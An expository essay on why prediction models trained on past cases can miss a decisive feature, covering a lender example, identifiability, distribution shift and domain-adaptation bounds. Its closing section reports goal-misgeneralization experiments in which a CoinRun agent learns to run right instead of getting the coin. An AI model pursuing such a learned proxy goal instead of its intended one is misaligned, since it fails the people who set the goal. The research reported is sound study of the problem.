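# When a Feature That Never Mattered Becomes Decisive: The Limits of Learning from Past Cases in High-Stakes Decisions

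## How a prediction model comes to give a feature weight

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compares expert judgment with tables and formulas based on past cases as ways of forecasting what a person will do. In one example, a table gives a 90 per cent chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema this Friday, because he goes on 90 per cent of Fridays. But this Friday he has a broken leg. Anybody who knows this will put the chance near zero, while the table still gives 90 per cent because it doesn't take broken legs into account. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, retells the example and reports Meehl's view that experts may notice exceptions like the broken leg, but formulas still predict better over many cases.

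A broken-leg case has since come to mean any case in which a rare, obvious fact outside the formula makes its prediction wrong. Cen and Raghavan (2022) point out in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* that lenders, judges and employers now use such formulas to help decide on loans, bail and whom to interview. Each formula predicts one person's future from other people's cases. If the person's case depends on a fact that made no difference in those others, or that nobody wrote down, the formula gives the fact no weight or the wrong weight. This happens because of how a model gets its weights.

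### From past cases to weights

An imaginary lender wants to predict which applicants will default, meaning fail to repay. It keeps a table with a row for each past borrower and columns for the borrower's income and debts. A third column, "employer in liquidation", reads "yes" if the borrower's employer was closing down and selling its assets to pay its creditors. A final column records whether the borrower defaulted. The first three columns are features, which are recorded facts about a case that a model takes as input. Default is the outcome, which the lender trains the model to predict.

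A feature's weight is how much the model's prediction changes when that feature changes. In a simple formula, the weight is a number that multiplies the feature. Other models, such as neural networks, don't have a single number for each feature, but we can still measure a feature's weight by changing only that feature and seeing how much the prediction changes.

People can set weights by hand. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 factors for men who came before the Illinois Parole Board, including age, type of offence and whether the man had ever held a job. He chose to give every factor the same weight, scoring each one 0 or 1 and adding up the scores. Even this crude sum predicted reoffending well. Recht reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

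A modern lender lets the past cases set the weights instead. It first picks a rule for scoring mistakes. A common one, the Brier score, takes the predicted probability of default, subtracts the outcome (1 for default, 0 for repayment) and squares the difference. The average over all $N$ past borrowers is then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the prediction for borrower $i$ and $y_i$ is what borrower $i$ did. A computer searches for the weights that make this average as small as possible. Researchers in machine learning call the procedure empirical risk minimisation, "risk" being their word for average error.

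Recht works out the best predictions under such a rule. The model cannot tell apart past borrowers whose recorded features are identical, so it must give them all the same prediction. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the share of that group that defaulted. For example, if 200 past borrowers had the same income, debts and entry in the third column, and 10 of them defaulted, a prediction of 5 per cent for each gives an average squared error of 0.0475. A prediction of either 10 per cent or zero gives 0.05.

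The weights then come from comparing groups. If borrowers on a given income defaulted at a rate of 3 per cent when their debts were low and 9 per cent when their debts were high, the best prediction is six percentage points higher for high debt than for low debt, and that difference is the weight of debt at that income. No lender has enough borrowers to fill every combination of features, so real models replace the table of groups with a formula that applies patterns found in one group to others. The computer usually finds the weights by adjusting them in small steps as long as the average error keeps falling.

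This procedure doesn't use the meaning of "liquidation". If the lender renamed the third column "column C", a model of this kind would have the same weights. The model can learn what a person knows about wages and failing firms only from the pattern of defaults in the rows.

Those rows describe people who applied to this lender in certain years, excluding those it turned away, because nobody could observe whether they would have repaid. The training distribution is the pattern of features and outcomes in the population that the past cases came from. Good average performance on new applicants depends on their resembling that population, which Recht says is often an unsafe assumption. He notes that some medical risk assessments stay the same for decades even though they lose their value within years.

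### Five ways to miss a decisive feature

Suppose a woman with a good income and small debts applies for a loan, but her employer went into liquidation last week. On income and debt alone, the model predicts that she will repay. A loan officer who weighed the liquidation properly would predict default. The liquidation is therefore a decisive feature, meaning a fact that would reverse the prediction or the decision in the case at hand if it were properly weighed. Whether it changes the model's prediction at all depends on what the past cases contained. The weight the model gives to such a feature can be missing or wrong in five ways.

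- An unrecorded feature has no column in the data: the lender never asked about employers, and the applicant gets the same prediction as anyone else with her income and debts.
- A constant feature has a column, but with the same value in every training case: all the past borrowers took out their loans in boom years, and the third column reads "no" from top to bottom.
- A redundant feature always moved together with another one in training: past borrowers with a failing employer had all lost their pay by the time they applied, so "yes" stood exactly where the income column showed zero, whereas this applicant still draws her full salary.
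- A formerly irrelevant feature varied in training but made no difference to the outcome there: a public fund used to pay the wages of people whose employers had failed, those borrowers repaid as reliably as the rest, and the government has since closed the fund.
- A rare feature turns up in too few training cases for anyone to estimate its effect: three borrowers out of 50,000 had a "yes", and one of the three defaulted.

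Professor Glotz's leg is an unrecorded feature. Adding a column for a feature helps only if its values vary across past cases. If Glotz had never been hurt before, an injury column would have held the same value for every past Friday, making his leg a constant feature instead.

The data used to build a prediction model always omit some of what affects the outcome, and usually a great deal. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a follow-up of prisoners whom Pennsylvania released on parole in the late 1970s, about a quarter of whom failed within a year. A model with three features (type of offence, number of convictions, and breaches of prison rules in the last year inside) had a correlation of 0.22 with the outcome, which means it accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation. Part of the remainder depends on facts that nobody could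 have recorded at the time, such as which old friends a man happens to run into in his first days out of jail. Dawes and colleagues say that a forecaster has to treat such facts as noise, however important they are, and add that the noise is not always random. This is a sensible policy for the forecaster, even though meeting the wrong friend can decide whether a particular man fails on parole.

Cen and Raghavan list their own reasons why a rule learned from data comes to have exceptions, and most of them match the five ways. Partial observability covers unrecorded features, sampling bias covers rare ones (their example is a medical condition that appears once in a whole dataset), and distribution shift covers much of the rest. Their fourth source, model capacity, matches none of the five, because the fault is in the formula and the data may be adequate. A straight line cannot fit a curve,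 and a model that adds up separate contributions from income and debt will go wrong if debt is dangerous only to people on low incomes. A lender can fix that with a more flexible model, but the added flexibility won't help with a column that reads "no" in all 50,000 records.

### Support and the kinds of distribution shift

Two further ideas from statistics help to sort the five ways. One is support, the set of feature combinations that can occur under the training distribution. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, define a point as belonging to the support if every region around it, however small, has a probability above zero. A combination in the support can still be missing from the data because it is uncommon and the sample was small. So when the lender finds that its third column is constant, it cannot tell from that column alone whether the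 population has no applicants with a different value or the sample happened to include none.

The other is distribution shift, any difference between the training distribution and the cases on which the lender uses the model. Statisticians write $x$ for the features and $y$ for the outcome, and they distinguish kinds of shift by what changes and what stays the same. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), a paper on estimating how common each class is in a network, defines the three standard kinds concisely.

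In covariate shift, the mix of features, $P(x)$, changes, but people with given features behave as before, so $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. For example, a lender that opens a branch in a poorer town sees more people with low incomes, but a low-income borrower is as likely to default as before. In prior probability shift, the outcome rates, $P(y)$, change while $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same. More borrowers default, but defaulters as a group have the same mix of features as before, and so do the people who repay. In concept shift, the same features come to imply a different outcome. Under the strict definition, $P(y \mid x)$ changes and $P(x)$ does not, though in practice both often change at once.

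When a formerly irrelevant feature starts to matter, that is a clear example of a change of relation. The lender has records of many past borrowers with failing employers, and they all support a weight of zero, which was correct until the government closed the wage fund. Training the model on more data from the same years would only make its estimate of this outdated weight more precise. However, the fund existed in every past case, and the lender had no column for it. If the data had included such a column, the fund's closure would count as a change in the inputs. Whether a shift is a change of relation therefore depends partly on which columns someone chose to keep.

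Constant and redundant features cause errors when the inputs change, typically by moving outside the support of the training distribution. With a constant feature, the new value has never been seen before. With a redundant feature, only the combination of values is new. The lender has seen applicants with full salaries and applicants with failing employers, but never an applicant with both. Chen and Xia show that the usual definition cannot determine whether the relation between liquidation and default has also changed for such applicants. The training distribution fixes the probability of an outcome only for features that can occur under it. For other features, any probability is consistent with the training distribution, so the gap between the old relation and the new one is arbitrary. Their own definition pairs new cases with nearby old ones, keeping the total distance between partners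 small, and compares how the outcomes are distributed within the pairs. This gives a definite number, but estimating it requires outcomes for the new applicants, and the lender has none when it assesses its first applicant from a failing firm.

Unrecorded and rare features can cause wrong predictions even when the distribution has not shifted. Suppose that one applicant in a thousand has always had a failing employer and still does. A prediction of 5 per cent is then still right for the woman's group but wrong for her, because the lender has no record that her employer is failing. If more employers failed in a recession, applicants with the same income and debts would default more often. To a lender that doesn't record employers' condition, the relation between those features and default would seem to have changed. When a feature is rare, the estimate of its effect rests on a small sample,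 so with three past cases, or thirty, it can be far off even if nothing has changed.

None of the five ways mainly involves a change in outcome rates. When only those rates change, the lender can correct its predictions by multiplying every applicant's odds of default by the same factor. This correction doesn't change the ranking of applicants or give weight to a feature that had none.

### When the decision falls on one person

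If a film service gives a feature the wrong weight, somebody may spend an evening on a film they dislike. A refused loan or a denial of bail also affects one person, but it is much harder to reverse. Cen and Raghavan mention an applicant who loses a house because she cannot get a loan, and a defendant who cannot provide for dependants from jail. The lender can tell the applicant only that its rule is right on average, because the computer minimised an average and the usual measures of success are also averages. A model with 95 per cent accuracy may be excellent, but an applicant cannot tell from that figure whether she is in the other 5 per cent.

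The missing fact may also count in the applicant's favour. Suppose another woman's recorded income was low last year because her failing employer had stopped paying her, and a solvent firm has since hired her. A model that gives liquidation no weight will refuse her because of her low income. If several lenders use the same model, they will all refuse her. Cen and Raghavan emphasise this repetition because human decision-makers also err, but one may accept a person whom another has turned down.

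The psychologist Gordon Allport took the complaint about averages too far in 1942, in a passage that Recht quotes. Even if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes offend again, Allport argued, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80 per cent chance of doing so, because the causes in his own life determine whether he will. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered this kind of argument in 1952. If every patient were unique, he wrote, a doctor's experience would be as useless as the statistician's tables, because both draw on what happened to other patients. Hill seems right about uniqueness in general, but his answer does not address the narrower complaint that a case differs from past ones in an identifiable way that bears on the outcome. Professor Glotz's broken leg and the liquidation of the applicant's employer are both differences of this kind.

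Courts have sometimes taken the narrower complaint seriously. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the United States Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences and required courts to consider the offender's character and record and the circumstances of the offence before imposing such an irrevocable punishment. Cen and Raghavan apply similar reasoning to rules learned from data. They argue that where the risk of harm is high, a decision-maker should presume that the person is an exception, and inflict the harm only when sufficiently confident that he or she is not. Part of their reason is that usually nobody can identify the exceptions beforehand, since anyone who could would already have corrected the rule. That holds well enough for exceptions that come from a rare feature or a crude formula, but it is less true of those that come from unrecorded facts. The woman whose employer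 is failing knows about the trouble, and a loan officer could find out by asking her.

Several kinds of evidence bear on how often a decisive feature goes missing and what can be done about it. Mathematics can establish what past cases leave open about a feature, and experiments on trained networks show how models resolve it. Population records and reports on working systems bear on how common the problem is among real people. Comparisons with human judges, tests of language models and court practice bear on who or what handles unusual cases better, and research on detection bears on whether a system can recognize that a case is new.

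## Theory: what training data can and cannot settle about a feature

The lender's model can take the form of a logistic regression, a standard formula for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. It adds up each borrower's weighted features to get a score,

$$z = w_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3.$$

$x_1$ is the borrower's debts, $x_2$ is 1 if the borrower has no pay coming in and 0 otherwise, and $x_3$ is 1 if the employer is in liquidation and 0 otherwise. $w_0$ sets the same starting level for every borrower, and $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are the weights. A second step turns the score $z$ into a probability of default, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

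The score is in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50 per cent risk of default, −2.2 about 10 per cent and +2.2 about 90 per cent. A feature with a weight of 4.4 can therefore raise an applicant's risk from about 10 per cent to about 90 per cent.

To find the weights, the computer looks for the values that would have made the actual defaults and repayments most probable. It maximises the likelihood,

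$$L(w) = \prod_{i=1}^{10{,}000} p_i^{\,y_i}(1-p_i)^{1-y_i},$$

which has one factor for each of 10,000 past borrowers: $p_i$ if borrower $i$ defaulted and $1-p_i$ if not.

The woman with the failing employer has small debts and a full salary, and without the liquidation her log-odds would be −2.2. If the true effect of liquidation is +4.4, her real risk is 90 per cent. How close the model comes to that figure depends on what the third column contained.

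### A column that never varied

If $x_3$ is 0 in all 10,000 rows, then $w_3x_3$ is 0 in every row whatever $w_3$ is, so the likelihood doesn't depend on $w_3$. Weights of 0, 4.4 and −100 fit the data equally well, and another ten million rows with $x_3 = 0$ would not distinguish them. Statisticians call such a weight non-identified.

The software still has to return a value for $w_3$. Many modellers add a ridge penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. Since $w_3$ doesn't affect the fit, the penalty alone sets it to 0. *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) explains that a ridge problem always has exactly one solution, because its objective is strictly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point). The lender therefore sees one definite weight and a score of 10 per cent for the woman, with no sign that the records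 played no part in setting that weight.

A decision tree gives her the same score for a different reason. It sorts borrowers by a series of yes-or-no questions, each chosen for how well it separates defaulters from the rest. A question about liquidation would send all 10,000 borrowers down the same branch, so the tree doesn't include one.

A neural network starts with small random weights, and training changes each weight on an input in proportion to that input. If the input is always 0, the weights on it stay where they started, unless the designer adds a penalty that shrinks them. When the input is first "yes", these random weights enter the calculation.

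Even the way the lender labels the column can change the woman's score. Suppose it had named the column "employer solvent" and entered 1 for everybody. Then $w_3$ is always added to $w_0$, and the records determine only their sum. Suppose that sum is −2.2 and the woman's debts add nothing to her log-odds. A computer that starts both numbers at 0 and adjusts them in small steps, without a penalty, adjusts them equally, so each ends at −1.1. The woman has a 0 in this column, so her log-odds are −1.1 and her score is 25 per cent. Under the original label, the same procedure would have given her 10 per cent.

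*Symmetries and Causality* (2026) points out that methods such as linear regression extrapolate by default, so users may need an explicit warning when a new case falls outside the support of the training data. Logistic regression also extrapolates by default.

A Bayesian analysis makes the uncertainty more explicit. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible weights, and uses the likelihood to update it to a posterior. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) calls a parameter non-identifiable exactly when the likelihood doesn't depend on it. When this is true of $w_3$ and the priors for the weights are independent, the posterior for $w_3$ equals its prior. With a normal prior centred on 0 and a standard deviation of 2.5, the woman's predicted risk is about 24 per cent, with a 95 per cent range from below 0.1 per cent to 94 per cent. The width of that range is useful information,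 but it comes entirely from the analyst's choice of 2.5.

The statistician Dennis Lindley argued that every parameter is identifiable in a Bayesian analysis, because a proper prior always produces a proper posterior. *Bayesian Causal Inference* (2022) considers it more informative to call a parameter only weakly or partially identifiable if its posterior still depends heavily on its prior in large samples. That description seems to fit this case better. The analyst cannot avoid this dependence on the prior by treating all values of $w_3$ from minus to plus infinity as equally plausible, because such a prior produces no proper posterior here.

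### Two columns that always moved together

In another set of records, the borrowers with failing employers were the same ones who had already lost their pay. Then $x_2 = x_3$ in every row, and the two features together add $(w_2+w_3)x_2$ to the score. If 90 per cent of these borrowers defaulted, against 10 per cent of otherwise similar ones, the records show that $w_2+w_3$ is 4.4, but not how to divide that total between the two weights.

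Ridge divides the 4.4 equally between the two features because the penalty is then $2.2^2+2.2^2 = 9.7$, compared with $4.4^2 = 19.4$ if one feature takes it all. The penalty also shrinks the total slightly, but this hardly matters with enough cases. The woman still draws her salary, so she has $x_3=1$ and $x_2=0$. Her log-odds are −2.2 + 2.2 = 0, and her score is 50 per cent. Her true risk is 90 per cent if liquidation alone raised the risk in past cases, and 10 per cent if loss of pay alone did.

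*Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008) describes this as a grouping effect: strictly convex penalties bring related features into the model together. The lasso, which penalizes the absolute sizes of the weights, has no such effect. Its penalty is 4.4 however that total is split between two positive weights, so the result can depend on the software. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) shows that the lasso solution is unique with probability one when the features come from a continuous distribution, but yes-or-no features don't come from one. Without a penalty, the records don't determine even the sign of a weight. For example, a $w_2$ of 6.4 and a $w_3$ of −2 fit the records just as well, and they give the woman a risk of 1.5 per cent.

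A Bayesian with the same normal priors as before would also predict 50 per cent, with a 95 per cent range from 3 to 97 per cent. The records determine the sum of the two weights but leave the prior on their difference unchanged.

This does no harm as long as the two columns keep moving together, because every way of dividing the credit between them then gives the same predictions. For the same reason, a test on held-out past cases cannot reveal the problem. McCormick (2026) demonstrates this in *Position*, a paper about what machine learning can discover in science, using simulated data in which one feature is a nearly exact copy of another. He trained 22 models (ten neural networks and twelve tree-based models) on the same 2,000 cases. Their average squared errors on new cases from the same source all fell between about 0.003 and 0.005. When he then changed the copied feature and kept the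 others fixed, the models' predictions differed widely. Experiments are needed to find out how networks divide the credit in practice.

### Three cases with the feature

Unlike a constant feature, a rare one leaves some information in the records. Suppose three of the 10,000 borrowers had a failing employer and were otherwise like the woman, and all three defaulted. Their part of the likelihood is $p^3$, which keeps rising as $w_3$ grows and never reaches a maximum. The unpenalised estimate is therefore infinite and the predicted risk is 100 per cent, a problem statisticians call separation. If all three had repaid, the estimate would be minus infinity and the predicted risk would be zero.

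If liquidation made no difference and each borrower had a 10 per cent risk of default, all three would default only once in a thousand times. The three defaults are therefore some evidence that liquidation signals a higher risk, unless the lender has searched through a thousand rare columns, in which case it should expect about one such result by chance. But the size of the effect remains very uncertain. A standard 95 per cent interval for the default rate runs from 29 to 100 per cent given three defaults out of three, and from about 1 to 91 per cent given one out of three.

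A prior keeps the estimate finite. *A weakly informative default prior distribution for logistic and other regression models* (2009) recommends a Cauchy distribution centred on 0 with a scale of 2.5, which favours modest weights but allows an occasional large one. With three defaults out of three, the most probable weight under this prior is about 4.2, and the woman's risk is 88 per cent. A normal prior with a standard deviation of 1 gives a weight of about 1.8 and a risk of 40 per cent. Both priors seem reasonable, but the lender would probably refuse the loan under the Cauchy prior and grant it under the normal one.

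*On the Use of Cauchy Prior Distributions for Bayesian Logistic Regression* (2015) shows that, even with a Cauchy prior, the average of the posterior can still be infinite under separation. Three defaults fit all very large weights almost equally well, and the Cauchy distribution gives those weights enough probability to make the average infinite. An analyst has to know to use the most probable weight or the median instead.

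### A zero that was once correct

Now suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 past borrowers had failing employers, that the public wage fund paid them all, and that they defaulted at the same 10 per cent rate as everyone else. The estimate of $w_3$ is close to 0, with a 95 per cent interval of about ±0.2. After the government closes the fund, the true weight becomes 4.4, far outside the interval.

New outcomes will correct the model only slowly if the lender simply adds them to the old ones. Suppose 18 of the next 20 borrowers with failing employers default. The default rate for such borrowers in the pooled records is then 118 out of 1,020, or less than 12 per cent, while the rate among the latest 20 is 90 per cent.

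A correct zero can also mislead when nothing has changed. Suppose the fund never covered agency workers, but every agency worker in the records happened to have a solvent employer. In these records, neither employer failure nor agency status makes any difference to default, yet an agency worker with a failing employer is at high risk. To represent this, the formula needs a new feature, $x_3x_4$, where $x_4$ is 1 for agency workers. This product is 0 in every past row, so it is a constant feature even though $x_3$ and $x_4$ both vary.

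Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, study a problem of this form. Their training data might contain experiments with one drug at a time, and the task is to predict the effect of several drugs together. If the separate effects simply add up, prediction is straightforward. If the drugs interact, it requires assumptions about how. In the simplest version of their model the outcome is

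$$Y = g(\beta_1x_1+\beta_2x_2+h(\varepsilon)),$$

where $g$ is a curve and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Because the noise enters before the curve is applied, random variation moves the single-drug cases along the same curve that a second drug would. The spread of outcomes in the single-drug experiments therefore carries information about combinations that nobody has tried.

This method gets more out of the data, but it depends on several conditions. The outcome must rise or fall steadily with the noise, and each dose must have occurred on its own in training. Šola and colleagues acknowledge that their neural-network software doesn't explicitly enforce all the assumptions behind their proofs. Default is also a yes-or-no outcome, so it lacks the continuous spread that the method relies on. Nor can the method learn the effect of a feature that never varied. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation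 Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) gives an example in which the training experiments vary two of three dimensions. The conditions for identifying the model hold, but it still cannot predict the effect of the third.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

These calculations illustrate Chen and Xia's point about cases outside the support. McCormick proves a version of it for data that occupy only a thin slice of the space of possible feature values, as the lender's records do when $x_3$ is always 0. If the class of formulas is flexible enough, any formula that fits the data can be changed by adding a smooth bump inside a region away from the slice, leaving it the same everywhere else. The new formula fits every past case equally well but gives different predictions in that region. Neural networks can approximate such bumps, so the argument applies in practice.

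He also proves that sample size makes no difference. Two worlds can produce the same past records even though liquidation has no effect in the first, where the woman's risk is 10 per cent, and her risk is 90 per cent in the second. A procedure that uses only the records receives input with the same distribution in each world, so it cannot identify the right one more than half the time in both worlds. Always answering "no effect" is right every time in the first world and wrong every time in the second, while tossing a coin is right half the time in either. To limit its worst error, a lender could predict 50 per cent, which is 40 points off in both worlds.

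Importance weighting is a well-known statistical remedy for differences between past and new cases. It weights each past case by how many times more common such cases are among the new ones. If 2 per cent of past borrowers and 20 per cent of new applicants have failing employers, each of those past borrowers counts ten times. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, prove that the reweighted average error equals the true average error on the new population if every kind of case in that population can also occur among the past cases. Otherwise, the reweighted error is always too low.

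In the example, when no past borrower had a failing employer, there is no such case to weight more heavily, and the formula for its weight divides by zero. Suppose the model predicts a 10 per cent chance of default for every applicant, but the 20 per cent with failing employers default at a rate of 90 per cent and the rest at 10 per cent. The true average squared error is 0.218. The reweighted past cases yield 0.072, because the calculation omits the fifth of applicants for whom the model does worst.

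Reweighting also works badly near the edge of the support. *Mandoline* (2021) describes how a few past cases can get very high weights, which reduces the effective sample size. If three of the 10,000 borrowers had failing employers and 20 per cent of new applicants do, each of the three gets a weight of about 667. The effective sample size, usually calculated as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares, is then about 75.

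The standard justification for reweighting is covariate shift, the assumption that people with given features behave as before. Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that this assumption is not enough. The old and new populations must also have similar features, and a single rule in the model's class must do well in both. If either condition fails, no method can guarantee success without outcomes from the new population. They also construct pairs of tasks that a learner cannot distinguish using its training data, where reweighting greatly improves the result in one task and ruins it in the other.

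### A bound with a term nobody can compute in advance

The best-known theorem on using a model in a new population appears in Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Call the past population $S$ and the new one $T$, and let $h$ be any rule that predicts default or repayment. Leaving out a correction for finite samples, the theorem is

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T) + \lambda.$$

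The left side is the rule's error rate in the new population, which the lender wants to know. The first term on the right is its error rate on past cases, which the lender can measure. The second is a distance between the two populations' mixes of features. It is based on the pair of rules in the model's class whose rate of disagreement changes most from one population to the other. Estimating this distance requires the features of new applicants but not their outcomes. The lender can approximate it by training a classifier to tell old applicants from new ones.

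The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of error rates on the two populations that any single rule in the class can achieve. If no rule does well on both, $\lambda$ is large, and success on the old population is a poor guide to success on the new one. Computing $\lambda$ requires outcomes from the new population, and Ben-David and colleagues remark that a user such as a lender who had enough of those would not need to adapt an old model.

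The closure of the wage fund changes $\lambda$ but neither of the two terms that the lender can estimate. Suppose a fifth of applicants have failing employers both before and after the closure, and the model predicts that everyone will repay. Its past error rate is 10 per cent, and the distance is zero because the mix of features hasn't changed. If the fund had stayed open, the best single rule would have been wrong 10 per cent of the time in each period, and $\lambda$ would be 20 per cent. With the closure, predicting repayment for everyone is wrong 10 per cent of the time before and 26 per cent after. Predicting default only for applicants with failing employers reverses the two figures. Either way the total is 36 per cent, so $\lambda$ is 36 per cent.

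A constant feature affects a different part of the bound. If no past borrower had a failing employer and a fifth of new applicants do, then two rules that differ only on such applicants agree on every past case and disagree on a fifth of new ones. This adds 20 percentage points to the bound, and the lender can notice the change in applicants before anybody defaults. A formerly irrelevant feature is more dangerous in this respect, because the lender can't tell from the new applicants' features that it now matters.

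Later work has softened the result without removing the obstacle. *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) derives a bound for averages over many rules, but the bound contains a similar term that nobody can estimate without outcomes from the new population. *An Improvement to the Domain Adaptation Bound in a PAC-Bayesian context* (2015) finds an upper limit for such a term when both populations share the same support, but the limit depends on a divergence between them that the user may have to guess. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) reports that $\lambda$ can be estimated consistently once some outcomes from the new population are available. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* describes settings in which unlabelled applicants can make up most of the data a learner needs, though even under strong assumptions the total grows without limit as the number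 of possible cases does.

In practice people often assume that $\lambda$ is small. Ben-David and colleagues did so when they tested their theory on Amazon reviews, training on one type of product and predicting whether reviews of another were favourable. They reasoned that one good rule probably exists for all products, because words of praise signal a favourable review whatever the product. This reasoning is sensible, and it relies on knowledge of language that they had before they looked at the outcomes. The bound's numerical value was of little use, because for books and DVDs the distance alone was well above one half.

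The same theory also bears on how long to keep old records. In one illustration, Ben-David and colleagues calculate that once a learner has about 3,130 outcomes from the new population, it does best to ignore the old data, however plentiful. The threshold depends on how complex the model is and how far apart the populations are. But the calculation confirms that old cases can outweigh better evidence, as the example of 18 defaults among 20 recent borrowers suggested.

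### What can fill the gap

*Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) states that reliable prediction outside the support is infeasible without added structure. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that existing methods typically get this structure by requiring data from the new population, assuming that its support lies inside the old one, or assuming a causal structure. For the lender, each option means adding data or an assumption that its 10,000 rows don't supply.

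Causal knowledge is often the most powerful. A loan officer knows that a firm in liquidation stops paying wages and that people without wages struggle to repay. If the records show that loss of pay raises the log-odds of default by 4.4, she can treat the applicant as someone who will soon have no pay and estimate a 90 per cent probability of default. She takes the size of the effect from past cases, but uses her causal knowledge to predict that this applicant will lose her pay.

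However, some causal assumptions don't help with a decisive feature. The method in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* relies on a principle of minimal change, under which whatever is new about a case doesn't affect the outcome. This holds for a photograph of a cow against an unfamiliar background, because the animal is still recognisably a cow. The method can keep a model from being distracted by irrelevant new features, but it assumes that no new feature is decisive, since a decisive feature by definition affects the outcome.

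Weaker knowledge can still narrow the range. Suppose the lender assumes only that neither liquidation nor loss of pay ever makes default less likely (a monotonicity constraint). With the redundant columns, both weights are at least 0 and their sum is 4.4, so $w_3$ lies between 0 and 4.4 and the woman's risk between 10 and 90 per cent. With the constant column, the same constraint gives only a lower limit of 10 per cent on her risk. McCormick recommends reporting such a range instead of a single answer when the data allow several. He also argues that a preference for simple explanations is an assumption like any other. A ridge penalty that sets $w_3$ to 0 builds in such a preference.

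An expert can supply an estimate of the weight directly. If an experienced officer believes that $w_3$ is about 3, give or take 1, a Bayesian model with that prior predicts a risk of about 66 per cent, which is much closer to the truth than 10 per cent. But the posterior for $w_3$ is still the same as the prior, so if the officer is mistaken, no number of records from solvent times will correct the error.

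The remaining option is data from elsewhere, such as another lender's records from a recession. McCormick illustrates this with Gregor Mendel's peas. He trained 60 neural networks to predict the offspring of pea plants, using data from only one kind of cross, then used them to predict the results of another. Among the networks that did about equally well on the original cross, forecasts for the new one differed noticeably. On average, they put the probability of round yellow peas at nearly half, whereas Mendel's theory puts it at a quarter. When McCormick added data from other crosses, with labels for the type of cross, the disagreement fell by more than two-thirds and the forecasts came close to Mendel's. The improvement came from a new kind of data, which might also help the lender, but the lender would have to assume that another bank's borrowers react to a liquidation as its own do. A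 language model trained on text about bankruptcies is another possible source of outside knowledge, though that knowledge may not fit the case either.

### How far the results reach

The theorems are about what follows from a given set of records, so they apply to people as well as computers. A loan officer who knew only the 10,000 rows would be in the same position as the model. Her advantage comes from what she knows from other sources.

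The model's answer may still be right, because most facts about an applicant have little to do with default. If a lender has 200 constant columns and only two would matter if they varied, a weight of 0 is correct for the other 198. The worst-case results don't assign a probability to the worst case, so someone who thinks previously constant features will very rarely be decisive can accept every proof and still keep the ridge penalty.

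How common such cases are therefore matters a great deal, and the mathematics does not determine it. If one applicant in a thousand has a failing employer, a model that ignores liquidation raises its average squared error from 0.09 to about 0.0906, an increase of less than 1 per cent, but its risk estimate for each such applicant is off by 80 percentage points. If one applicant in five has a failing employer, the average squared error more than doubles. The same 10,000 past cases are compatible with either proportion.

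## Controlled experiments on trained networks

When past cases don't determine how much weight a feature should get, the software still assigns it one. Researchers study which weight a neural network assigns by training it on data in which two features always occur together, then testing it on cases in which they don't. The best-known experiments of this kind date from 2020 to 2023.

### A coin that was always at the end

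In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The network's only input was the pixels on the screen. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a network has no labelled past cases but gets rewards for what it does, and adjusts its weights to get more of them. Reaching the coin earned 10 points, and nothing else earned any.

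In all 100,000 training levels the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Going to the coin and going to the far right therefore earned the same reward, which makes the coin a redundant feature. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the character still avoided the obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the network's skills carry over to the new levels but the goal does not.

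The researchers also measured the coin's weight almost directly. One part of the network, the actor, chooses the moves, and another, the critic, estimates the reward still to come. The researchers compared the critic's estimates for 950 images with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference. The only object that had ever earned a reward therefore had a weight of about zero in the critic. The actor and the critic had also learned different substitutes for the coin. The critic's estimates were highest when the character was touching the end wall, but when the researchers made that wall permeable, the character ran through it all 114 times it got there.

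A character that always runs right will hit many coins by accident, so the failure rate needs a baseline. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training and tested the network on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The network got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them, while a simple script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.50 per cent. The difference is too large to be chance, but Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the network was merely better than the script at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level the character kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it. Armstrong and colleagues scored the game differently from Langosco and colleagues, so the two papers' failure rates are not directly comparable.

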